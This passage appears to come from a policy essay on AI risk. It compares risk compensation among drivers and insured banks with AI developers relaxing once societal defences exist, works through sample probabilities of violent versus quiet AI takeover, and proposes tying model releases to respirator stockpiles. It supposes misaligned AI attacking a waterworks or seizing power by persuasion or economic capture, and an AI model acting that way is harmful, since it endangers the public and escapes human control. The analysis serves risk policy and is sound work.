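Evidence from other fields is mixed on whether protecting people from harm leads them to take more risks. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American car safety rules had not reduced road deaths overall, because drivers took more risks and killed more pedestrians. But Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found in 2003 that seat belt laws saved lives, with no significant sign that belted drivers endangered others. In banking, Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache studied 61 countries and found in 2002 that explicit deposit insurance tended to make crises more likely, especially where institutions were weak.

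A developer whose AI attacks a waterworks can leave much of the loss to others, as a bank with insured deposits can. In that respect, AI developers resemble banks more than careless drivers, who may die in their own crashes. This is only an analogy, and developers who expect a misaligned AI to kill them too have a strong reason to be careful.

Even moderate risk compensation could cancel the benefit, because harm tolerance protects against only some kinds of takeover. Suppose there is a 4% chance of a violent takeover and a 4% chance of a quiet one, by persuasion or economic capture, for a total of 8%. Harm tolerance halves the violent risk, so the total falls to 6%. If developers respond by taking more risks, and this raises both remaining chances by a third, the total returns to 8%. If both rise by half, the total reaches 9%, which is higher than it was without harm tolerance.

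Governments can limit this effect by making developers wait until the defences are in place. For example, a regulator could bar companies from training or releasing a model above some level of biological skill until a fixed share of essential workers have respirators that fit. Developers would then have a reason to help pay for the respirators, and nobody could use a planned stockpile to justify a release.
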